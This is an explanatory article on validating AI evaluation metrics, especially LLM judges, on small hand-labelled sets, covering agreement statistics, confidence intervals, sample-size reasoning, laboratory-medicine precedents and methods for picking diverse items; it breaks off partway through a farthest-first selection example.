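# Validating an AI evaluation metric on a small hand-labelled set: how many items, which items, and what the result supports

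## What does it mean to validate a metric, and how does that differ from ranking models?

An AI evaluation metric is an automatic procedure that takes a system's output and returns a score or a verdict. Developers use metrics because human review is slow and expensive. A team that changes its chatbot every week cannot pay people to read ten thousand answers each time. Older metrics for text, such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, count the words and short phrases that an output shares with a reference text. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used a language model to do the scoring. They write instructions that describe good and bad outputs, show the model one output at a time (or two side by side, asking which is better), and record its reply. This kind of metric is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", or simply a judge.

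A judge makes mistakes, so its scores mean little until somebody has compared them with human judgement. For this comparison, people score a set of items, each of which might be an answer, a summary or the transcript of a conversation. Their scores, called human labels, serve as the standard, although people also err and disagree. The labelled items form the validation set. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, call this work "meta-evaluation" to distinguish evaluating a metric from evaluating a system. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, recommend validating a judge on each specific task before using it.

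Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes a common routine for validating an LLM judge. Researchers collect expert ratings on a convenience sample (whichever items are easy to get) and measure how well the judge agrees with them. If agreement clears a threshold they chose, they drop the experts and let the judge score everything else. Kim adds that they typically don't justify the number of items. "Validated" then means that the judge's scores match a chosen reference, which *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) points out is only one aspect of validity.

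### Three claims about one set of items

Suppose a team wants to know how often chatbots invent facts. Its automated judge compares each answer with the source document and flags the answer if it contains a claim that the document does not support. The team picks 40 answers, eight from each of five chatbots, and deliberately includes long and short answers, medical and legal ones, and both obvious and subtle errors. People then read all 40 and mark the ones with an invented fact. The team might want to draw any of the following conclusions from this one exercise.

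| Claim | What the team compares | What it samples | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The metric agrees with people on single items | The judge's verdict and the human label, item by item | Items | 40 items |
| The metric puts models in the right order | Each model's average from the judge and from people | Models, and the inputs they answer | 5 models |
| Model A is better than model B | A's outputs and B's outputs | Inputs only; the two models are fixed | 8 answers from each |

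Agreement between the judge and the human labels on single items is evidence about the metric, so it does not matter which chatbot wrote which answer, or whether the chatbots are any good, as long as the items resemble those the judge will later score. This is why a researcher can say that a small set tests the metric and does not rank models.

A claim about how systems rank needs a different calculation. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, arrange the scores in two grids, one for the metric and one for people, with a row for each of N systems and a column for each of M inputs. For the system-level correlation, they average each row and correlate the N metric averages with the N human averages. For what they call the summary-level correlation, they correlate metric and human scores across the systems for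 each input, then average the M results. The team with five chatbots has five points for its system-level correlation, and would still have five if it labelled four thousand answers. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) makes a related objection to testing judges on responses without regard to which system produced each one, because such a test leaves out things that matter when the judge has to rank systems.

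To claim that a metric ranks models well, including models outside the study, a researcher has to treat the models as a sample, as well as the inputs. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrate this with the bootstrap, a method that draws new data sets at random from the original, with repeats allowed, to see how much a figure varies. Redrawing only the inputs gives a range of plausible correlations for the particular systems studied, while redrawing both systems and inputs gives a range for systems and inputs of the same general kind. In three collections of human-scored summaries, they computed a 95% range from half of the systems and inputs and checked whether it contained the system-level correlation in the other half. It did so 58% to 70% of the time when only the inputs were redrawn, and 82% to 98% of the time when both were.

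"Chatbot A invents fewer facts than chatbot B" is a claim about two products, and the metric is only a tool for testing it. Suppose people find an invented fact in one of A's eight answers and in three of B's eight. A gap that size could easily be chance. The team also picked the answers for variety, so the counts reflect its choices as much as how often each chatbot invents facts. Neither these human labels nor a perfect metric applied to the same answers could settle which chatbot invents fewer facts.

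### Agreement on forty items

People mark 10 of the 40 answers as containing an invented fact. Statisticians call these the positive items, meaning only that they have the property in question. The judge flags 9 of these 10 and 3 of the other 30.

| | People: invented fact | People: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Judge does not flag | 1 | 27 | 28 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

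Several statistics come out of this table:

- Accuracy, the share of all items on which judge and people agree, is (9 + 27) / 40 = 90%.
- Sensitivity (or recall), the share of human-positive items that the judge flags, is 9 / 10 = 90%.
- Specificity, the share of human-negative items that the judge leaves unflagged, is 27 / 30 = 90%.
- Precision, the share of flagged items that people also marked, is 9 / 12 = 75%.

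Precision is lower because there are three times as many clean answers as bad ones. A 10% error rate on 30 clean answers produces three false alarms, compared with only nine correct flags.

A judge that never flags anything would still score 75% accuracy on a set where 30 of the 40 answers are clean, and its score would rise as the answers that should be flagged became rarer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes this problem in an automatic pipeline, partly a language-model judge, that sorts citations into real and fabricated. The pipeline reached 96% in a first validation, but that figure did not distinguish it from a judge that calls every citation real. The author then labelled another 150 citations, chosen to include many more fabrications, and judged 73 of them fabricated. The pipeline's recall and precision on fabrications were both 0.781, which makes it usable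 but a good deal less reliable at detecting them than 96% suggests.

Cohen's kappa deals with the same weakness by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. In the example the judge flags 12 of 40 items, or 30%, and people mark 25%. If the two worked at those rates with no connection between them, they would both say "invented" on 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of items and both say "none" on 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 60%, and

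kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75.

The judge has a kappa of 0.75, which means its agreement is three quarters of the way from chance to perfect. The judge that never flags anything has a kappa of zero.

Two judges with equal accuracy can have different kappas, because chance agreement depends on how the verdicts are spread over the categories. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether language models respect the norms of research integrity, the judge GPT-5.5 matched the human majority on 90.8% of cases, almost the same as the invented judge here, but its kappa was 0.857. These figures imply chance agreement of only about 36%, so the verdicts must have been spread over more than two categories. Researchers also differ in how they describe kappa values. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable behaviour in AI models, calls a kappa of 0.71 "substantial",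 following a widely used scale by Landis and Koch. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark of appeal-court judgments, uses the same word for 0.452, which is only "moderate" on that scale.

### Graded scores

Many judges give marks on a scale instead of a yes or no. The metric and people can't be expected to give exactly the same marks, so researchers usually report a correlation. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 when the metric and people put the items in the same order, 0 when the orders have no relation, and −1 when one order reverses the other.

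| Answer | People's mark | Judge's mark | People's rank | Judge's rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2. For n items without ties the formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)), which gives 1 − 12 / 120 = 0.9. (With ties, tied items share an average rank, and the ordinary correlation of the ranks takes the place of the shortcut.)

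A correlation of 0.9 shows excellent agreement on the order of the answers, but the judge scores every answer higher than people do, by 2.6 marks on average. With a pass mark of 6, people would pass two of the five answers and the judge would pass four. Spearman's correlation doesn't measure this difference, so it suits a metric used to sort items but can mislead about one used to report a pass rate.

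Real correlations tend to be lower. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in language models' answers to users, annotators rated 198 answers from 1 to 5, with three ratings per answer. The judge's scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.557 for how technical an answer was and 0.423 for how helpful it was. These figures are higher than the agreement between individual annotators, probably because averaging three ratings reduces the effect of individual quirks. All 198 answers came from one model, GPT-4o mini, so they can be used to measure agreement on items but not to rank models.

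### One judge, three results

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested all three kinds of claim on the same 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, a public site where a user reads two anonymous answers and votes for the better one. The battles covered 33 pairings of nine systems. For the judge Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, kappa with the individual votes was poor, at 0.30, but its ranking of the nine systems matched the human ranking with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so the two rankings agreed on 34 of the 36 possible pairs. In the 23 pairings where human votes showed a clear winner, the judge picked the same winner 22 times.

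The low kappa and the good ranking are compatible. A single user vote is noisy, but much of the noise cancels over the about 120 battles in an average pairing. Kappa was also lower because Han and Kim had excluded human votes for a tie, so every tie from the judge counted as a disagreement. Averaging does not cancel a consistent bias, though, and another judge in the study, GPT-6 Luna, reached a tau of only 0.17.

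### How often researchers check, and on how many items

The largest count of how often papers validate an LLM judge comes from *Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026), a meta-analysis of 14,171 papers from four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. It used language models to extract each paper's evaluation methods and kept the 3,334 papers on the thirty most common text-generation tasks. Of these, 679 used a judge, and 254 of those (37%) explicitly compared it with human evaluation. In 2025 alone, 46% of papers used a judge and 16% validated one, which is about a third of those that used one. The cost of human evaluation does not explain all of the missing validation, because 179 of the 433 papers that ran both a judge and a human evaluation never compared the two.

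These counts also come from a metric, which the authors checked on a small hand-labelled set. Nine researchers read 90 papers and decided whether each one contained such a comparison. Their labels matched the language model's on 88.9% of the papers, with a kappa of 0.67. The model had labelled 72 papers "yes" and the researchers 70, so chance alone would have produced agreement on two thirds of the 90 papers. Kappa between the human readers was lower, at 0.45, so the 37% is best read as approximate.

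Narrower reviews find different rates, partly because they count different things. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, found that 13 of 49 medical studies involved no human experts and that the other 36 had a median of three. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) counts 23 of 33 papers as having checked their judge, but a check in only one of a paper's languages was enough. Some papers had checked their judge only in the languages where its reliability was least in doubt.

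*Order in the Evaluation Court* does not tally how many items people labelled, and the number varies widely between studies. Each of six annotators labelled 30 responses for *EUDAIMONIA*, four legal experts reviewed 50 random cases for *AppellateGen*, and three annotators went through 1,000 responses for *SciIntBench*. For *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether assistants offer useful help that the user did not ask for, the researchers kept 258 ratings by crowd workers and found a kappa of 0.50, using a version that gives partial credit for near misses. They concluded that the judge was good enough for comparing overall pass rates. They did not estimate kappa for each model separately, because dividing the items by model and type of situation left only about four in each group.

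## Why can a few dozen items be enough, and how precise is the answer they give?

The number of items a study needs depends mainly on the size of the difference it is meant to detect. A judge that works is far more accurate than one that guesses, so a small set is enough to tell them apart. Two good chatbots may differ by only two or three percentage points, and detecting that gap takes thousands of answers.

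### Fifteen items against a coin

Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on a set where half the items deserve a yes. Tossing a coin for each item would match the human labels half the time on average, but could score higher by luck. On 15 items there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 equally likely sequences of right and wrong verdicts, and 576 of these contain at least 12 right ones. The probability of getting 12 or more right by tossing a coin is therefore 576 / 32,768, or 1.8%. The probability of getting 11 or more right is 5.9%. Researchers usually rule out luck when it would produce a result at least as good less than 5% of the time, or less than 2.5% if they split the 5% between surprisingly good and surprisingly bad results. By either standard, ruling out luck on 15 items takes at least 12 correct verdicts.

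The team also needs a good chance of passing a judge that deserves to pass, a chance statisticians call the power of the test. A judge with a true accuracy of 90% gets 12, 13, 14 or 15 items right with probabilities of 12.9%, 26.7%, 34.3% and 20.6%, so it passes about 94% of the time.

Now suppose the team wants to know whether a chatbot that answers 73% of questions correctly is better than one that answers 70% correctly. If each chatbot gets its own questions, the usual formula for the number of questions per chatbot is

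n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. With 0.70 and 0.73, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.407 / 0.0009, or about 3,550 questions for each chatbot. The number is so large because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the chatbots. Halving that gap roughly quadruples the number of questions.

The team can use fewer questions by giving both chatbots the same ones. Only the questions that one chatbot gets right and the other gets wrong help to decide which is better. If these make up 15% of the set, a three-point gap means that one chatbot alone is right on 9% of all questions and the other alone on 6%. Detecting this imbalance takes about 1,300 questions, still nearly ninety times as many as the judge needed to beat the coin.

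Small sets are also useful for exposing a bad metric. Suppose a company advertises that its judge catches 95% of invented facts, but the judge misses three of the first ten that people find. If the advertised figure were true, three or more misses in ten would happen only about 1.2% of the time. A claim that allows no exceptions is even easier to refute. One flagged quotation is enough to disprove the claim that a judge never flags a sentence copied word for word from the source.

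The last argument for small sets is that careful labels are expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the example of CUAD, a collection of 510 contracts that law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of about $2 million, or roughly $3,900 per contract. At this price, 40 contracts would cost about $157,000, and few teams could pay for the thousands needed to compare similar models.

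### Beating a coin is a low bar

The argument from 15 items assumed equal numbers of positive and negative items. In the running example, a judge that never flags anything is already 75% accurate. To beat it on 15 items with the same mix, a judge would have to get all 15 right, because an accuracy of 75% would yield 14 or more correct about 8% of the time. A judge with a true accuracy of 90% gets all 15 right only 21% of the time, so the test's power for the same judge has fallen from 94% to 21%.

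A judge that clearly beats the do-nothing judge may still not be accurate enough to use. A team that plans to publish error rates or block answers automatically usually has a minimum accuracy in mind. The closer that minimum is to the judge's true accuracy, the more labelled items the team needs to show that the judge exceeds it.

| Accuracy the judge has to beat | Items needed if its true accuracy is 90% |
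|---|---|
| 50% (a coin) | 12 |
| 75% (never flagging, in the example) | about 55 |
| 80% | about 110 |
| 85% | about 360 |

These numbers give 80% power under the 2.5% standard. The table has 12 items instead of the 15 above because 15 gave more power than that. The judge in the example got 36 of 40 right. A judge with the do-nothing judge's 75% accuracy would score that well only 1.6% of the time, so the team can rule out a true accuracy of 75%. It can't rule out 80%, because a judge with that accuracy would get 36 or more right about 8% of the time.

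The number of items needed therefore depends on the claim. The alternative annotator test, which is used to decide whether a judge can replace human annotators, often needs about 100. A few dozen items are enough to show that a metric tracks human judgments, but seldom enough to show that it meets a demanding standard.

### The range around a percentage

A pass or fail result leaves out much of what the labels show. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of values for the true result that fit the data. The method used to calculate it produces ranges that contain the true value in 95% of samples.

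For a percentage, a good choice is the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If the judge's true accuracy is p, its accuracy on n items will usually fall within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. The Wilson interval contains every value of p that passes this check against the observed accuracy, p̂. Solving for p gives

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

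where z is 1.96. For 36 correct verdicts out of 40, z²/n is 0.096. The centre is (0.900 + 0.048) / 1.096 = 0.865 and the half-width is 0.095, so the interval runs from 77% to 96%. It extends further below 90% than above it, because there is more room below.

The simpler formula in most introductory textbooks is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed proportion and n is the number of items. The table applies both formulas to the running example.

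| Statistic | Count | Observed | Wilson interval | Textbook interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 36 of 40 | 90% | 77–96% | 81–99% |
| Sensitivity | 9 of 10 | 90% | 60–98% | 71–109% |
| Specificity | 27 of 30 | 90% | 74–97% | 79–101% |
| Precision | 9 of 12 | 75% | 47–91% | 51–99% |

Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are all 90%, but the estimate of sensitivity is much less precise because only ten answers contain an invented fact. Its interval runs from 60% to 98%, so the judge might miss as few as one invented fact in fifty or as many as two in five. Sensitivity matters most if the team wants the judge to catch invented facts, and describing the study as having 40 items overstates the evidence for it. Labelling another 360 clean answers would bring the total to 400 but leave the interval for sensitivity unchanged.

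The number of items in the rarer class therefore determines how precise a validation study is. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* reports a recall of 78.1% on 73 fabrications, which has a Wilson interval of 67% to 86%. This is much narrower than the interval from ten positive items, but it still covers both mediocre and fairly good detectors.

Kappa is just as imprecise. The judge in the example has a kappa of 0.75, and the standard large-sample formula gives an interval of about 0.52 to 0.98. That interval runs from "moderate" through "substantial" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale, so the verbal label for a kappa from 40 items may depend as much on chance as on the judge.

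All these intervals assume that the items are a random sample of the cases where the team will use the judge, so they don't include any error from choosing answers for variety.

### No errors in forty

A judge can get a perfect score on 40 items and still make mistakes on others. If it errs on a share e of items, it gets 40 in a row right with probability (1 − e)⁴⁰. This probability is 5% when e is 7.2%, so a judge that errs on about one item in fourteen would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

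If the judge makes no errors, dividing 3 by the number of items approximates the upper limit on its error rate. For 40 items this gives 7.5%, close to the exact 7.2%. To bring the limit down to 1%, the team would need 299 items without an error. Each class needs its own calculation, so a judge that caught all ten invented facts could still miss up to 26% of them in general. The 7.2% and 26% are one-sided limits, which means the whole 5% risk is that the true error rate is higher. A two-sided Wilson interval allows only half that risk above its upper limit, so the limit is slightly higher, at 8.8% for 40 items.

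### The range around a correlation

A judge that gives marks on a scale needs a different interval. Correlations cannot go above 1, so the uncertainty around a high correlation is lopsided. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a transformation that stretches the scale near its ends and makes the uncertainty roughly symmetrical:

f = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

For Spearman's correlation r, Bonett and Wright proposed in 2000 a standard error of √((1 + r²/2) / (n − 3)) on the Fisher-transformed scale, where f = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)). The researcher takes f ± 1.96 standard errors as a 95% confidence interval and converts both ends back to correlations with r = (e²ᶠ − 1) / (e²ᶠ + 1).

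Suppose a judge's marks have a Spearman correlation of 0.5 with people's marks on 40 answers. Then f is 0.549, the standard error is √(1.125 / 37) = 0.174, and the interval for f runs from 0.208 to 0.891. Converted back to a correlation, the interval runs from 0.20 to 0.71. The table shows how this interval narrows as the set grows, with the Wilson interval for an accuracy of 90% beside it.

| Items | Spearman 0.5 | Spearman 0.8 | Accuracy 90% |
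|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 to 0.78 | 0.50 to 0.93 | 70–97% |
| 40 | 0.20 to 0.71 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 77–96% |
| 100 | 0.33 to 0.64 | 0.70 to 0.87 | 83–94% |
| 400 | 0.42 to 0.57 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 87–93% |

Precision grows with the square root of the number of items, so ten times as many items narrow an interval only to about a third of its width. The first few dozen labels therefore add the most precision per label. With 20 items and a correlation of 0.5, a team can barely conclude that the judge and people agree at all. With 40 items at the same correlation, it can rule out that the judge's marks are unrelated to people's, but it can't tell whether the relation is weak or strong.

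The formula is an approximation, and it works less well when many items share the same mark, as they do on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Formulas that fail on small sets

The textbook interval for sensitivity extended to 109%, which is impossible, and the formula also fails in ways that are harder to notice. It relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent values approximately follow a bell curve. With few values, the bell curve is a poor fit, especially when the true percentage is near 0 or 100.

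The textbook interval can perform badly on a small set. With ten positive items and a true sensitivity of 90%, the judge catches all ten about 35% of the time. When it does, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 100% and misses the true value. It also misses in the rare cases where the judge catches five or fewer. Overall, the nominal 95% interval contains the true sensitivity only 65% of the time, compared with 93% for the Wilson interval.

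Bowyer and colleagues ran a much broader test. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 artificial sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. Since they knew the true accuracies, they could count how often each kind of interval contained the right value. The textbook interval did so too rarely. Even at 100 items, its 95% version contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval came close to its target at every size, and so did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and then updates on the results. For 36 out of 40, both intervals run from 77% to 96%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an older "exact" method, was wider than necessary, which is the safer error.

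Bowyer and colleagues also found that the bootstrap does badly on small sets. It redraws items from the original set, so if the judge made no errors on 40 items, none of the redrawn sets contains an error either, and the interval for the judge's accuracy is 100% to 100%.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reached the same conclusion from simulations with 15 to 100 items. The simulations covered yes-or-no results, scores between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5, using both samples from real benchmark results and artificial data. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost every case, and Arawjo strongly advises against them for sets of fewer than 100 items. A variant called the smooth bootstrap reached its target for scores and ratings, but its intervals became too wide as the sets grew. For a single yes-or-no rate, Arawjo recommends the Wilson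 interval, as Bowyer and colleagues do.

Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Arawjo about how to compare two systems that answer the same yes-or-no questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. In Arawjo's simulations, an interval by Bonett and Price did better in the worst cases and took much less computing time. This disagreement doesn't affect a team that only wants to know how accurate its judge is.

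Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. It also requires at least 15 human labels when it uses them to correct a judge's scores. Arawjo describes the cutoff as only loosely informed by the simulations, so it does not separate worthless samples from safe ones. The cutoff is still a useful warning for the running example, where the 40 answers exceed it but the ten that determine sensitivity do not.

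Arawjo's simulations dealt with averages and differences between averages, so they do not directly show how well the bootstrap works for kappa or Spearman's correlation. Bowyer and colleagues tested the bootstrap on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and so draws on several cells of the two-by-two table, and found that the intervals were again too narrow. As an alternative, they generate thousands of two-by-two tables that fit the observed counts, calculate F1 for each, and take the middle 95% of the results. A team can do the same for kappa.

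Even the Wilson interval is unreliable when the items are not independent. Suppose the five chatbots in the example all answered questions about the same eight documents. If the judge misreads one document, it may make the same mistake on all five answers about it, so the 40 answers carry less information than 40 unrelated ones. Bowyer and colleagues simulated sets with questions grouped like this, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave accurate intervals at every set size. A team that uses the Wilson interval can avoid the problem by taking each answer from a different document.

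### The forty samples of laboratory medicine

Medical laboratories have validated measurements on a few dozen samples for decades. When a laboratory buys a new machine for measuring cholesterol, for example, staff check whether it agrees with the old one. They split each patient's sample, measure it on both machines and study the differences. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute's guideline EP09, *Measurement Procedure Comparison and Bias Estimation Using Patient Samples* (2013), tells clinical laboratories to analyse at least 40 samples and recommends at least 100 for manufacturers. The samples should cover the whole range that the machine can measure.

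These still appear to be the minimums. *Measurement Procedure Comparison and Bias Estimation Using Patient Samples* (Budd, 2018) is the corrected version that replaced the 2013 text, and the published list of corrections includes no change to the sample numbers. *Mitigating the risk of tube shortages* (Korf, Rusch and colleagues, 2025) cites the guideline as recommending 100 pairs of samples for validation and 40 for verification, which means checking that a method meets existing requirements. Korf's team was testing alternative blood-collection tubes in South Africa during a feared shortage and could not reach 100 pairs, so they used 50 for some tests and 25 for others. Some hospitals use well over 40. In *Analytical agreement and clinical interchangeability of routine complete blood count parameters* (2026), researchers in Hanoi compared two blood-count machines on 100 specimens.

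The reasoning behind the 40 resembles the case for small, varied validation sets in AI. Westgard QC's *The Comparison of Methods Experiment*, a lesson for laboratory staff, recommends at least 40 specimens but treats their quality as more important than their number. According to the lesson, 20 specimens chosen to cover the range of values will probably give better information than 100 taken as they arrive at the laboratory. Staff use the results to fit a line that relates the new method to the old one, and widely spaced points determine its slope more precisely than points clustered in the middle. In the lesson's example, the line is Y = 2.0 + 1.03X, so a cholesterol level of 200 on the old method comes out as 208 on the new one. The laboratory then decides whether an error of 8 matters for patients.

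However, forty samples are enough in a laboratory partly because laboratory measurements agree far more closely than AI judges and people do, so the precedent is weaker for AI metrics. Westgard QC advises laboratory staff to rely on a simple fitted line only if the correlation between the two methods is at least 0.99. With 40 samples, an ordinary correlation of 0.99 has a confidence interval of about 0.98 to 0.995. With 40 items, a Spearman correlation of 0.5 has an interval of 0.20 to 0.71, and the judge's correlations with human ratings in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* were about that size.

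EP09 also covers only tests that produce a number. A judge that flags answers is closer to a test that gives a positive or negative result, and those tests fall under a different guideline, EP12. *Evaluation of Qualitative, Binary Output Examination Performance* (Budd and De Vore, 2023) presents the current edition of EP12, which covers sensitivity and specificity. *Validation of Performance of Qualitative Tests* (Westgard and Westgard, 2021) uses coin tosses to explain how little information each yes-or-no result provides. Twenty tosses of a fair coin can easily produce anything from 30% to 70% heads, whereas 10,000 tosses produce between 49% and 51%. It also notes that EP12 recommends reporting agreement rates with 95% confidence limits.

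*Analytical performance of 17 commercially available point-of-care tests for CRP* (2023) used both approaches to evaluate rapid tests for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. For tests that report a number, it followed EP09 and used 40 samples, four from each of ten concentration ranges. For tests that only place a patient in a category, such as "between 10 and 40 milligrams per litre", it used 100 samples, 25 per category, to get adequately narrow confidence intervals. The 100-sample design is the closer precedent for an AI judge that sorts answers into categories.

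Regulators have accepted fewer items for a single yes-or-no question. Westgard and Westgard report that the US Food and Drug Administration advised trying each COVID-19 antibody test on 75 specimens taken before December 2019. If specificity was at least 98%, the manufacturer did not have to test for confusion with a list of other viruses and conditions. A test could therefore have at most one false positive in 75, and the Wilson interval for that result runs from 93% to almost 100%. The rule could screen out poor tests, but a test that passed might still have had a true specificity well below 98%.

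Laboratories also use larger sets to look for unusual failures. Westgard QC recommends 100 to 200 specimens when a new method works on a different principle from the old one, because some patients' blood may contain a substance that interferes with only one of the methods. If two groups of patients are known to give different relationships between the methods, CLSI says a manufacturer should study 100 samples from each. Its examples include pregnant women and people on dialysis. The equivalents for a judge would be a writing style that causes it to make errors, or a subject or language in which it behaves differently. A pooled set of 40 answers, with perhaps a dozen on legal topics, can reveal a difference between subjects only if that difference is very large.

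A related guideline, EP21, gives an explicit reason for the number 40. It deals with the spread of differences between two methods, particularly the limits that contain the middle 95% of them. Westgard QC explains that this requires at least 2 / 0.05 = 40 samples. With 40 samples, the 2.5% beyond each limit is exactly one sample, so each limit depends heavily on the most extreme differences that happened to turn up. EP21 therefore recommends 120 samples for a typical study. Its minimum of 40 is the smallest number for which the calculation makes sense, and it wasn't chosen for precision.

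### Choosing a number

AI evaluation has no accepted minimum of its own. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several research groups. It explains how to search the records of AI systems at work with automatic "scanners", many of which are language-model judges, and it lists the right sample size for validating a scanner among the field's open questions. The researchers' own example is a scanner that detects when an AI agent refuses a task. They found the sample size hard to determine and settled on 25% of their dataset, following earlier work. They report 99.0% accuracy over four categories on 400 samples, which gives a Wilson interval of roughly 97.5% to 99.6%.

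This result is precise because it uses 400 samples, and it hardly matters that they were a quarter of the dataset. Labelling 25% of 160 records would give only 40 labels, which can leave a wide interval, while 25% of 16,000 would give 4,000. Even a small percentage of a huge dataset can be enough.

A team can work out how many answers to label from the precision it needs. Suppose it expects a sensitivity of about 90% and would accept an interval from 77% to 96%. It needs 40 answers that contain an invented fact. To get that many from a random sample, it would have to label about 160 answers if a quarter of all answers contain one, and about 2,000 if only one in fifty does. Few teams will label 2,000 answers to find 40, so most search for the rare cases instead of relying on random sampling.

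## How are items picked for diversity, and does it beat picking at random?

A random sample of 40 answers can miss whole kinds of answer. If one answer in twenty is about tax law, the sample will contain no tax answers about 13% of the time, rising to 45% if only one in fifty is. Random samples also contain near-duplicates, which people spend hours labelling. Teams select for diversity to avoid both problems. The team in the running example did it by hand, and several algorithms can do it when the pool is too large to read.

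### Sampling within known groups

Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups, called strata, and draws items at random within each one. With proportional allocation, a stratum that holds 10% of the pool gets 10% of the picks, so the sample has the same mix as the pool. With equal allocation, every stratum gets the same number of picks, so rare groups make up more of the sample than of the pool. Taking eight answers from each of five chatbots is equal allocation, although the team in the example chose the eight by hand rather than at random.

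A team can define strata using anything it knows about every item before labelling, including the judge's verdict. Using the verdict makes rare cases easier to find. Suppose 40 of 2,000 answers contain an invented fact, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. It flags 36 of the 40, plus 196 of the 1,960 clean answers. People who read 40 flagged answers would find about six with invented facts, whereas 40 random answers would contain fewer than one on average. The judge's misses remain hard to find, because only 4 of the 1,768 unflagged answers contain an invented fact.

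*The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of how language models make up details about their users, chose its validation set this way. Its judge had sorted about 143,616 claims into four classes, and the researchers drew 100 from each. Each hundred had to include at least eight of the 12 models, five of the six tasks and 20 of the 150 invented users. For each score it checked, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) took 15 items from each of nine models and spread them evenly over the judge's output levels. Both studies hid the judge's labels from the human annotators. The second also warns that its figures describe the validation sample, not average agreement over the whole benchmark.

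Strata make an estimate more precise only if the items inside each one are alike in whatever the team is measuring. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) shows that, for estimates of a model's performance, grouping inputs by how well the model will probably do on them brought larger gains than grouping them by content. The same reasoning suggests that a team measuring a judge's accuracy should group answers by how likely the judge is to be wrong. Grouping by topic helps only if the judge errs more on some topics than on others.

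### Spreading the picks out

When the team has no useful categories, an algorithm can pick a varied set of items by comparing the texts themselves. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and similar texts get similar lists. The algorithm then picks texts whose lists differ from one another.

Suppose six answers lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 15, and the team can afford to label three. One option is k-means clustering. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, give a version that takes one item from each cluster:

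1. Choose three starting centres, for example 0, 6 and 15.
2. Assign each point to its nearest centre. The groups are {0, 1, 2}, {6, 7} and {15}.
3. Move each centre to the average of its group, which gives 1, 6.5 and 15.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes group. Here none does.
5. From each group, take the point nearest the centre. The picks are 1, then 6 or 7 (they tie), then 15.

The algorithm is meant to minimise the sum of squared distances between the points and their centres, which is 2.5 here, but it can stop at a worse grouping. If the centres start at 0, 1 and 2, it ends with {0}, {1, 2} and {6, 7, 15}, which gives a sum of 49.2, and it doesn't pick 15. Software therefore usually runs the algorithm from several starting positions and keeps the result with the lowest sum.

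Farthest-first selection starts from one point and keeps adding the point that is farthest from its nearest pick. Starting from 0, it adds 15. It then compares the remaining points:

| Point | Distance to 0 | Distance to 15 | Distance to nearest pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

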